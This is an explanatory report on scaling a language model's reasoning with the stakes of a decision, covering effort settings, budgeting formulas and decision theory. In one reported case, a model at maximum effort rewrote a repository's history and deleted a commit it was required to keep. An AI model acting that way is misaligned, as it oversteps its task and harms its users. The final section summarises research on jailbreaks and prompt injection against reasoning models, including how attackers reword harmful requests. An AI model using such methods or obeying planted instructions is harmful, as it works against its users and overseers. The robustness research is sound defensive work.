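# Scaling a language model's deliberation with the stakes of a decision, not only its difficulty

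## Thinking time, difficulty and stakes: the basic ideas

A large language model produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Many current models, which developers call reasoning models, write out their working before they answer, usually out of the user's sight. The tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens, and their number is the usual measure of how long a model "thought". OpenAI says its models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, depending on the problem, and it bills for them like other output.

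Inference-time compute is the computation used to run a model, as distinct from training it. More of it tends to produce better answers, but it also costs money and makes people wait, so some rule has to determine how much each task gets. Most such rules are based on the task's difficulty and leave out the stakes, meaning the harm that would follow if a wrong answer or action were put to use. An easy edit to a payroll file may have much higher stakes than a hard puzzle. The question throughout this report is whether the amount of thinking should depend on the stakes as well as the difficulty.

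### Four ways to spend more

The most familiar way to give a model more thinking time is to have it write out more reasoning before it answers. A developer can also have the model attempt the same task several times from scratch. Researchers call longer reasoning sequential and repeated attempts parallel, a distinction that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) sets out.

Repeated attempts help little unless the system can pick out a good one. For arithmetic, a majority vote over the final answers often works. For other tasks, developers add a checker, such as a set of software tests or a second model that scores solutions. Some checkers, known as process reward models, score partial solutions so that a system can drop an unpromising line of reasoning early. *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* (MIT News, December 2025) reports that Young-Jin Park and colleagues found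 that existing process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. A system that relied on those scores would have stopped thinking too soon, so the team recalibrated them first.

The fourth way is to hand the task to a stronger and more expensive model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts all four as test-time compute, another name for inference-time compute. They are alike for budgeting purposes because each uses extra resources that can be given to some tasks and not others.

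### Who sets the amount

The model partly controls how much it thinks. Because of their training, reasoning models tend to write more reasoning on tasks that look complicated, and some can skip it entirely. With Anthropic's "adaptive thinking", Claude models determine for each request whether to think and how deeply.

The developer shifts that tendency with an effort setting. OpenAI has seven levels, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic has five, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at high effort. The setting also affects tool calls, which are requests to run a program or look something up, so an agent on low effort makes fewer tool calls as well as thinking less. Anthropic warns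 that low effort makes one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, more likely to stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts.

Companies build these levels in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several: Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning, the makers of Kimi K3 penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and Inkling's makers applied a penalty to every token. None of these methods guarantees that a higher level does better on a given task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at "high" and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight. This drop is not good evidence that the extra thinking did harm, because each task ran only once per level, and the team's repeat runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals are about as common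 as chance would produce. There is firmer evidence that higher levels cost more. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

The companies advise developers to choose an effort level mostly by the complexity of the task. OpenAI suggests low effort for drafting and customer support, and high effort for hard reasoning and complex debugging. Its advice mentions stakes briefly, listing "high-value tasks" under high effort and security review under the level above. Leaving the choice to the model has not worked well so far. When Sun and colleagues had models pick their own effort level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than picking at random.

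A router is a separate piece of software that reads a request and decides whether to give it more or less computation. The router in *Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicts for each query whether a strong model is worth calling. ChatGPT has had a router that, according to The Decoder, switches to the slower "Thinking" model when it detects a more complex question. OpenAI later made it optional, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users choose how much the model thinks. Routers can also use criteria other than complexity. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of routing sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

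### Allocation by difficulty

Researchers have mostly treated the choice of how much thinking to give each question as a budgeting problem. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) gave an early and clear statement of this problem in *Learning How Hard to Think*. They start with a batch of questions and a fixed total number of attempts, and ask how to divide the attempts among the questions to maximize the total expected quality of the answers.

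They first let the model make many attempts at a set of training questions and record how the result improves with each one. They then train a small predictor that uses the model's internal state after it has processed a question to estimate how much a first attempt would add, how much more a second would add, and so on. When a new batch of questions arrives, the predictor runs on all of them before the model answers any. The system then gives each successive attempt to the question with the largest predicted gain until the budget runs out.

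For tasks that an attempt either solves or doesn't, the gain has a simple form. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, and so attempt number k + 1 adds $p(1-p)^k$. Putting numbers in shows why the hardest question is not always the best place to spend:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Gain from a second attempt | Gain from a fourth attempt |
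|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 25% | 18.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 25.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 9.0 points | 0.1 points |

One more attempt helps little on a question the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty, and the point of greatest benefit shifts towards harder questions as the number of attempts grows.

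The name "difficulty-based" is therefore slightly imprecise. Difficulty is how likely a given model is to fail a task. Damani and colleagues call their predictor a difficulty model, but it predicts the marginal gain, which is how much extra compute raises the probability of success. Other researchers do allocate compute by difficulty itself. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, surveyed 221 papers on allocating compute and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. On benchmarks that a model mostly solves, the best published rule of this type captured half or more of the improvement that an ideal allocation would bring over an equal split. On hard benchmarks, it captured at most 13%, even when Bae supplied it with the true success rates.

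Predicting the gain works better, within limits. On mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues matched the results of an equal split with 25 to 50% less compute at moderate and high budgets. On programming problems, the method was less reliable. The model couldn't solve half of them at all, and if the predictor gave one of these a 1% chance of success instead of zero, the system could make many attempts at it. At high budgets, the version that worked out a new allocation for each batch did worse than an equal split. Sorting questions into coarse bins beforehand fixed this, because the impossible problems then shared a bin and a budget with the improbable ones.

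The more recent method of Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, puts the same idea in terms of prices. For each question x the system may take 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples and return the majority answer. Each budget b has an accuracy Acc(x, b) and a cost C(b), and the best budget is the one that maximises

$$\mathrm{Acc}(x,b) - \lambda\, C(b),$$

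where λ is a price on compute. At a price of zero every question gets the maximum. As the price rises, questions drop to cheaper budgets, and a search finds the price at which average spending meets the target. Working out these ideal budgets requires running the model many times on every question, so Zhai and colleagues do it once, offline, and then train a small classifier to guess the ideal budget from cheap features such as the length of the question. With DeepSeek-V3 on 200 competition mathematics problems and an average budget of two samples, the classifier reached 56.2% accuracy, against 51.7% for an equal split and 57.1% for the ideal allocation. On grade-school word problems, where the model was already right 94.6% of the time, it reached 96.5%.

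Variants differ in what they allocate and when. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, allocate reasoning tokens instead of attempts. *When2Think* (2026) trains the model to adjust how much it reasons. The trained model uses an average of 619 tokens on the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 1,199 for another model. The aim hardly varies across these methods. *Route-and-Generate* (2026), for example, seeks to allocate reasoning under a fixed compute budget "to maximize correctness".

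### Two tasks with the same chance of failure

Zhai and colleagues' formula gives every correct answer the same value, whatever the question. Average accuracy does too, since it counts failures and divides by the number of tasks. This suits a mathematics benchmark, where a wrong answer has no consequences.

He and colleagues describe a case where it is a poor fit. A coding assistant has to edit some documentation and run a database migration, a script that moves stored records into a new structure. A mistake in the documentation would be a typo that briefly confuses a reader, while a mistake in the migration could corrupt the records and take weeks to repair. Suppose each job has a 30% chance of failure with ordinary thinking and a 20% chance with extra thinking, and the budget allows extra thinking for only one.

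A difficulty-based method gives no reason to prefer either job, because the two are equally hard and extra thinking would raise accuracy by ten percentage points on either one. Whichever job gets the extra thinking, the expected number of correct jobs is 1.5 out of two, an average accuracy of 75%.

Each job can also be given a consequence weight that measures how much its failure matters, such as 1 for the typo and, say, 100 for the corrupted records. The consequence-weighted loss is the sum of each job's weight times its chance of failure. With the extra thinking on the documentation, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.2. With the extra thinking on the migration, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.3. Accuracy is the same either way, but the expected damage is about a third lower when the extra thinking goes to the migration. Average accuracy is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

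The value of extra thinking depends on how much it reduces the chance of failure, as well as on the stakes. If it cut the migration's chance of failure by only two percentage points, it should still go to the migration, because two points at a weight of 100 outweigh the documentation's ten points at a weight of 1. If it made no difference to the migration, it should go to the documentation, however high the migration's stakes. A method that ignores the marginal gain can waste compute on dangerous tasks as well as hopeless ones.

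These quantities don't always rise together in real data either. He and colleagues examined SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems taken from GitHub, and estimated how serious a failure on each would be. The rank correlation between seriousness and difficulty, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation, stayed between −0.11 and +0.05, whether a simple rule, a language model or human annotators rated the seriousness. The correlation between difficulty and the gain from stronger systems was −0.78, meaning that the hardest problems tended to gain the least. Both of those measures come from the results of the same 16 systems, so part of the correlation probably results from how they were calculated, although it persisted when the team removed the problems that no system solved. On a mathematics benchmark, the correlation between difficulty and gain was positive, at +0.26. How well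 difficulty predicts gain therefore depends on the kind of work, and on the software problems difficulty was useless for predicting stakes.

### Thinking longer, declining and checking

Thinking longer is only one response to high stakes. The assistant could also decline the migration, or write the script and leave it for an engineer to approve. A system can get one of these decisions right and another wrong.

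A model abstains when it declines to answer or act. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) compares a slip in a practice algebra problem, which a student can correct with little harm, with a wrong medication dose. A model needs more confidence before it answers the dosing question, however long it has already thought. Longer thinking also does not reliably improve the decision whether to answer or abstain. Lei and colleagues gave models a mixture of questions that have an answer and questions that call for a refusal, for example because they lack necessary information. When reasoning was switched from off to high, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but its rate of correct refusals on the others fell from 79% to 63%.

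Whether to act without a check depends on the safeguards between the model's output and its real-world effects. An engineer can run the migration on a copy of the database first, which protects the records even if the model reasons badly. A model's own checking is a weaker safeguard. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, cleaning up a code repository, the model GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit, a saved version of the code, that the task required it to preserve.

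An outside check can also determine how much thinking a task gets. Sun and colleagues tried a policy that starts every task at the lowest effort and repeats it at the highest only if an external test fails. It solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, for every model and benchmark they tried, and usually cost less. But the policy adds thinking only after a low-effort attempt has failed. That is a sensible way to save money on a documentation change or a migration run on a copy. On the live database, the first failure may already have corrupted the records, so any extra thinking has to come before the script runs.

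## What decision theory says about stakes and thinking time

Thinking before an irreversible step takes time and money but may prevent a loss. Decision theorists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s. According to *Selecting Computations* (2012), by Hay, Russell and colleagues, Matheson noted in 1968 that choosing what to compute is itself a decision and can be analyzed like any other. The same year, I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory, set out in 1991, whose central quantity is the value of computation.

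### The value of computation

A piece of thinking changes what a reasoner believes, and its beliefs determine which action looks best. Let b stand for the beliefs before the thinking and b′ for the beliefs after it. Let U(a | b) be the expected utility of action a under beliefs b, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is (money will do here). The value of computation is then

$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost of the thinking},$$

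where the average runs over the beliefs that the thinking might produce. A reasoner should pick the computation with the highest value, and should stop and act once no computation has a positive one.

Suppose the coding assistant from the previous section has written a migration script and is 80% sure that it is correct. Running a correct script is worth $100, running a faulty one loses L dollars, and holding the script back is worth nothing. If L is $10, running the script has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = $78. With perfect thinking, which would always reveal whether the script is correct, the assistant would run it only if it was correct. That has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = $80, so perfect thinking adds only $2. If L is $300, running the script without more thinking is worth $20, and perfect thinking adds $60. If L is above $400, the assistant would hold the script back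 without more thinking, so perfect thinking adds $80 however large L is.

Stakes therefore enter the formula through the utilities, but they matter only to the extent that thinking might change the action. If the assistant would run the script no matter what it worked out, further thinking has no value, even when a fault would be very harmful.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), by Eric Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, applies this reasoning to medicine. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no ventilator, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she gets one needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, with a risk of pneumonia. The computer should recommend ventilation only if the probability of respiratory failure is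 above a threshold, which depends on how bad these outcomes are.

The computer estimates that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables, and the estimate becomes more precise as it calculates. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. The system, Protos, therefore alternates between calculating and checking whether calculating further is worth the delay. In sample cases, the answer was often clear well before the full calculation would have finished.

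Hay and colleagues prove that a reasoner who looks only one step ahead never thinks too long but may stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes several steps, none of which would change the decision alone. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, found this shortcut untenable in general, but it worked well in their program for the board game Othello, which soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

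### Pricing tokens but not errors

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, brought the value of computation to language models by turning it into a training reward. For a question x, a correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward is

$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z).$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, l(z) is the number of reasoning tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. The reward is high when reasoning makes the correct answer much more likely than it was without reasoning and uses few tokens.

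In each round of training, the model writes four chains of reasoning for every question. The procedure scores them, keeps those that beat the average for their question, and trains the model on them. De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on two small Llama models, using questions in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the results with those of STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, whatever its length. The larger model averaged 146 tokens against STaR's 215, and the smaller one 171 against 223. Both were at least as accurate as with STaR. The smaller model also learned to vary its effort, using 72 tokens on questions it could answer without reasoning and 145 on the rest. On a separate test of general knowledge, the larger model scored 36.4% against STaR's 40.2%, so the shorter reasoning may sometimes reduce accuracy, although the margins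 of error overlap.

This reward has no term for how serious an error is. If the same number of tokens improves the answers to a trivia question and a question about a drug dose equally, the reward is the same for both. The reward differs even more from expected loss because it uses logarithms. It is the same for raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% as for raising it from 50% to 100%, though the second change prevents fifty times as many errors.

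Neither feature is essential to the approach. De Sabbata and colleagues note that developers can tailor the utility term to any property they can measure. A version that accounts for stakes would multiply the reduction in the probability of error by the harm the error would cause, and leave the penalty on tokens unchanged.

### How much thinking a given loss justifies

A simple model shows what such a version would recommend. Suppose a model that answers at once is wrong with probability e, and every further unit of thinking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. After n units, the probability of error is e·exp(−λn), where λ is the rate at which thinking removes errors. (Zhai and colleagues used the same letter for the price of compute, which is c here.) If an error costs L, the expected total cost is

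$$L\,e\,\exp(-\lambda n) + c\,n.$$

More thinking pays as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The expected loss falls at the rate λeL·exp(−λn) per unit, and setting this equal to c gives the best amount:

$$n^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lambda e L}{c} \quad \text{if } \lambda e L > c, \qquad \text{otherwise } n^* = 0.$$

For example, a model might be wrong on a task 40% of the time without thinking (e = 0.4), with λ = 0.5 per thousand tokens and a price of $0.01 per thousand tokens. About 1,400 tokens of thinking would then halve its chance of error.

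| Cost of an error | Best amount of thinking | Price of that thinking | Remaining chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6,000 tokens | $0.06 | 2% |
| $10 | 10,600 tokens | $0.11 | 0.2% |
| $100 | 15,200 tokens | $0.15 | 0.02% |
| $1,000 | 19,800 tokens | $0.20 | 0.002% |

A thousandfold rise in stakes justifies only 3.3 times as much thinking. Each tenfold rise adds 4,600 tokens, because that is how much thinking it takes to cut the chance of error by a factor of ten. The remaining expected loss is two cents in every row.

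A little more thinking can still greatly reduce the expected loss. If the model spent only 6,000 tokens on the $1,000 task, it would be wrong 2% of the time, for an expected loss of $20. Spending another 14 cents on tokens would eliminate nearly all of that loss.

If thinking reduces errors more slowly, with λ = 0.02, halving the chance of error takes about 35,000 tokens. At stakes of $1, the first thousand tokens would cost one cent and save about 0.8 cents, so the model should answer at once. Thinking is worth its cost only when an error costs more than $1.25. At stakes of $1,000, the best amount is about 334,000 tokens, which cost $3.34. That is more than the tens of thousands of tokens that OpenAI gives as the upper range for one request, so a developer might have to spread the work over several attempts.

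Stakes also affect which tasks are worth thinking about. At stakes of $1, the best amount of thinking first rises as tasks improve more slowly with thinking, reaching about 14,700 tokens at λ = 0.07. It then falls, and is zero at λ = 0.025. At $1,000, the same slow tasks justify hundreds of thousands of tokens. A developer who sets thinking time by difficulty alone would give these tasks the same number of tokens at both stakes, and so would get at least one case wrong.

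### When errors fall more slowly

The modest growth in the table depends on the exponential curve. That curve is exact for repeated independent attempts with a reliable checker, because each attempt leaves the same fraction of the remaining failures unsolved. Horvitz and colleagues' medical network is a rough precedent. Its range of uncertainty around the probability shrank exponentially, halving about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time.

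Other curves give very different answers. If the chance of error falls as a power of the thinking, e·n^(−α), the same calculation gives

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\alpha e L}{c}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 1, doubling the thinking halves the error, and the best amount of thinking grows with the square root of the stakes. At the same prices and the same e, the best amount is about 6,300 tokens when an error costs $1 and 200,000 when it costs $1,000, or 32 times as much. With α = 0.5, a thousandfold rise in stakes raises the best amount a hundredfold.

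The best amount of thinking grows even faster with the stakes when accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Researchers have observed this pattern in language models, and Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive it from a model of reasoning as a search through learned skills. The gain from one more token is then inversely proportional to the number already used, so the best number of tokens is directly proportional to the stakes. A thousandfold rise in the stakes would justify a thousand times the thinking, but only until accuracy nears its ceiling and can no longer rise at the same rate.

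These curves can all describe the same model, because the average curve over many tasks looks different from the curve for any single task. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent solved 14.2% of software tasks with one attempt each and 37.0% with eight. If every attempt at every task had a 14.2% chance of success, eight attempts would have solved 71%. A mix of easier and harder tasks would produce a shortfall like this, because extra attempts soon solve the easier tasks and do little for the rest.

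Suppose each task's error falls exponentially with n, at a rate that varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean μ. The average error is then e/(1 + μn), which for large n is the power curve with α = 1. A developer who can't tell in advance which tasks respond quickly has to plan with this average curve. Not knowing a task's difficulty is therefore a reason to let thinking grow faster with the stakes than the table suggests.

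A reasoner that can observe its own progress doesn't need to decide beforehand how long to think. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, from 1945, it collects evidence until the odds in favour of one hypothesis are high enough. In a similar example from Hay and colleagues, an action succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with both cases equally likely at the start, and the reasoner can simulate it as often as it likes. Each simulated success doubles the odds of the better case, and each failure halves them.

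A reasoner that stops once successes and failures differ by five is wrong about 3% of the time and needs 14 simulations on average. Stopping at a difference of ten cuts the error rate to 0.1% and takes 30 simulations on average. A thousandfold rise in stakes raises the best stopping difference by about ten, which adds about 30 simulations. The number of simulations grows with the logarithm of the stakes, as in the exponential model, but it now varies from case to case, depending on how soon the evidence becomes clear.

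Hay and colleagues also prove that, for any of these curves, the average number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the migration script with a $10 loss, perfect thinking was worth $2, so at a cent per thousand tokens the average should never exceed 200,000 tokens. The limit applies only to the average. In their example, successes and failures can keep cancelling out, and a reasoner following the best policy may then spend more than the whole decision is worth. It is still right to continue, because it can't recover what it has already spent and the next simulation is worth its cost.

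### Dividing a shared budget

The calculations so far assume that a developer has no fixed budget and can buy as much thinking as is worthwhile for each task. He et al. derive the best way to divide a fixed budget among tasks when the system can handle each one with a cheap or an expensive method, and upgrading to the expensive method costs the same for every task.

If w is a task's consequence weight and Δ is its marginal gain from the upgrade, upgrading the task reduces the consequence-weighted loss by wΔ. Every upgrade uses the same amount of the budget, so the budget limits only the number of upgrades, and the best choice is to upgrade the tasks with the largest positive wΔ. Replacing any of these with a task that has a smaller wΔ would raise the loss.

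An invented example with a budget for two upgrades shows how this differs from ranking by stakes or by gain alone:

| Task | Weight w | Gain Δ | wΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the documentation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Fix the layout of a report | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Migrate the customer database | 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Change access permissions | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Upgrading the two tasks with the largest gains, the documentation and the report, reduces the loss by 1.3. Upgrading the two with the highest stakes, the migration and the permissions change, reduces it by 2.0, all from the migration. Upgrading the migration and the report reduces it by 3.0, the most of any pair. The permissions change gets no extra compute because its gain is zero, but it may well need a human reviewer.

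Whether extra compute helps can depend on how it is used as well as on the task. In He and colleagues' experiment with the Claude agent, more attempts clearly helped, but a larger budget of thinking tokens did not consistently help. For that agent on those tasks, high stakes would have been a reason to make more attempts, but not to think longer in each one. The rule also requires an estimate of Δ before the work starts. He and colleagues could not estimate it reliably, so the version they tested in practice ranks tasks by stakes alone.

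The exact rule no longer holds when upgrades differ in cost. The natural replacement is to rank them by wΔ per dollar, but this can fail when the budget is small. Suppose the budget is $10, one upgrade costs $6 and reduces the loss by 7, and two others cost $5 each and reduce it by 5 each. The $6 upgrade has the best ratio, but buying it leaves only $4, which is too little for either of the others. Buying the two $5 upgrades instead would reduce the loss by 10.

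### Error floors, handing over and delay

In the exponential model, enough thinking can make the chance of error as small as one likes, but real tasks often have a floor on the error rate. If a request is ambiguous, or the database contains an undocumented column, a language model can reason for hours and still be wrong. If 1% of answers stay wrong however long the model thinks, and each error costs $1,000, the expected loss is at least $10 per answer.

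A $5 check that catches every error before it does damage is the better buy, and it would still be worthwhile if it caught only somewhat more than half of the remaining errors. A check that catches them all becomes worthwhile at stakes of about $500. Below that, the developer should accept the remaining errors. In this case, high stakes justify spending more on something other than thinking. The same is true if reasoning past some point introduces errors, because higher stakes can't then justify going past that point.

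The option of not acting limits the loss in a different way. In the slow task with λ = 0.02, suppose the assistant can hand the work to an engineer for $3. At stakes of $100, the best course is to think for about 219,000 tokens and then act, at an expected total cost of $2.69. At $1,000, thinking and then acting would have an expected cost of $3.84, so the assistant should hand the task over without thinking. The best amount of thinking therefore rises with the stakes up to about $186, then drops to zero.

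The switch is so abrupt because the model in this example gets no evidence about whether its solution is sound. When such evidence is available, it may be worth thinking first and handing over only the doubtful cases, as with the migration script.

Delay can cancel the effect of stakes altogether. The price c has so far been a price for tokens, which is the same whatever the task. In an emergency the main cost of thinking is the harm that occurs in the meantime, and that harm tends to be greatest when the stakes are high. If each thousand tokens' worth of delay costs a fixed share k of the stakes, then c = kL, and L drops out of the formula:

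$$n^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lambda e}{k}.$$

With e = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and a delay cost of 1% of the stakes per thousand tokens, the best amount of thinking is 6,000 tokens, whether an error costs $1 or $1 million. If the delay cost is 5%, the best amount is 2,800 tokens, and if it is 20% or more, the model should act immediately.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, represents delay in a similar way, multiplying the value of the answer by a factor between zero and one that shrinks with time. Making the answer a thousand times more valuable scales its value equally at every moment, so the best time to stop thinking stays the same. Faster decay can also change which method is best. In Horvitz's medical example, one method of calculating improves quickly at first and then levels off, while another ends up more precise. The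 quick method is the better choice when the patient's condition becomes critical. For the most urgent cases, Horvitz suggests working out advice in advance, when delay does little harm, and storing it.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) uses Protos to demonstrate the effect of urgency. In one example, a patient has very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or fluid loss. One treatment removes fluid from the body and the other adds it, so the wrong choice could kill the patient. With the standard estimate of how fast delay does harm, Protos calculated for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made the benefit of that treatment decay eight times as fast, Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. It stopped before ruling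 out fluid loss because more certainty was no longer worth the delay.

These are worked demonstrations, and one of the two men supplied the medical judgements. In some cases faster decay made Protos deliberate for longer, because the treatment threshold moved with the estimate and stayed close to it. But faster decay usually shortened deliberation, so a system needs to distinguish serious errors from urgent decisions. A payroll run that isn't due until tomorrow can have high stakes even though a short delay does almost no harm.

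### Always thinking as long as possible

For a single high-stakes decision with no deadline, a developer would be nearly right to skip these calculations and have the model think as long as it can, because tokens are cheap compared with serious mistakes. In the $1,000 example with λ = 0.5, thinking twice as long as the best amount wastes 18 cents, while thinking half as long costs an extra $2.71 on average. A developer who is unsure of the best amount should err on the long side, provided that longer thinking doesn't make the answers worse.

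It does less well as a policy for every task. The next table gives the total cost of 1,000 tasks, including tokens and expected losses, when an error costs $1 on most of them and $1,000 on a few. All the tasks follow the exponential curve with λ = 0.5.

| Policy | One costly task in 1,000 | 100 costly tasks in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens on every task | $100 | $2,078 |
| 19,800 tokens on every task | $198 | $200 |
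| Best single length for every task | $94 | $172 |
| Length matched to the stakes | $80 | $94 |

When costly tasks are common and the developer can't tell which they are, long thinking everywhere is reasonable insurance. When costly tasks are rare, long thinking everywhere costs about twice as much as short thinking everywhere, even after counting the occasional expensive error. Matching the length to the stakes is cheapest in both columns, but it saves only $14 over the best single length in the first, or 1.4 cents per task, compared with about 8 cents per task in the second.

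The savings are larger if errors fall more slowly with more thinking. With the power curve at α = 1, matching thinking time to stakes reduces the total from $179 to $130 when one task in 1,000 is costly, and from $1,271 to $514 when 100 are. These figures assume that the developer knows the stakes of each task at no cost. If a system has to estimate them, perhaps by having another model read each request, the estimate must cost less than matching saves.

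## Experiments on whether more reasoning makes models harder to attack

The calculations in the previous section depend on how much the chance of failure falls when a model reasons more. Researchers have measured this directly for failures that an adversary causes. They attack a model, vary how much it reasons, and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the adversary gets the model to do what they want.

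Some of these attacks are jailbreaks, requests worded to get help the model should refuse to give. Others are prompt injections, instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Injections are especially dangerous for agents, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may send money or delete files.

### The first experiments

This work starts with *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned by requesting more or less effort, as a developer would to improve ordinary answers. They did not train the models to resist the attacks, and in the text experiments they did not tell the models what to expect.

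The simplest tasks were sums, multiplications and competition mathematics problems. Each prompt included a marked block of text that the attacker controlled and the model was told to ignore. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Some attackers filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model that could try up to 25 times and learn from its failures. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed strength the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more.

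The attack success rate did not always decline steadily. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the right answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often at somewhat higher levels, and then fell towards zero as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little reasoning the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction even when it was trying to.

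In the browsing task, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained the answer along with planted instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. It also reduced attackers' success at making the models break a set of OpenAI's rules, chosen because anyone could tell whether a response broke them. (Whether reasoning helps models follow rules when nobody is attacking them is a separate question.)

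Human attackers had more success, though extra reasoning roughly halved it. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When researchers replayed successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with most of the drop occurring by the third level.

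### Why clear rules matter

Tests with requests for help with misuse gave mixed results. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies and scored the worst tenth of the responses. More reasoning improved this score almost steadily. But an automated attacker that could rewrite the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts, regardless of how much the model reasoned.

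Their explanation is that reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but a rule with gaps may not settle the case. A sum has one right answer, so a model that thinks carefully enough will reach it. But an attacker with a harmful request can remove signs of bad intent and ask for general information that also has legitimate uses. The policy may permit an answer, in which case even a model that reasoned perfectly would give one. The automatic grader compared the answer with the original harmful request, so it could still count the attack as a success. Human evaluators often disagreed about such cases.

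Some of the attacks recorded as successes were therefore probably not failures of the model. Zaremba and colleagues based this view on reading sample responses, but did not test it by rerunning the attacks under a more precise policy. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule more reliably with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

They list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

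1. It can separate its input into parts, telling instructions from data and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. Someone has specified what it may and may not do, and how to resolve conflicts.
3. It knows those specifications.
4. It can apply them to particular cases, including cases unlike those in its training.

The experiments show that reasoning helps a model apply specifications, but not that it helps with the other three conditions. If a policy doesn't cover a dangerous case, a developer should rewrite the policy or have a person decide, because a model that reasons longer still has no definite rule to apply.

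### Open models and visible reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made a model answer immediately when it reached its budget and prompted it to continue if it stopped reasoning early.

The benefit appeared in these smaller models too. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. When attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, its resistance rose from around 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute both gains mainly to prompts that told the models explicitly what to ignore or protect.

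Reasoning made little difference for plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a similar result. The model responded harmlessly to 98.45% of such requests without extended thinking and 99.06% with it, and the margins of error overlap.

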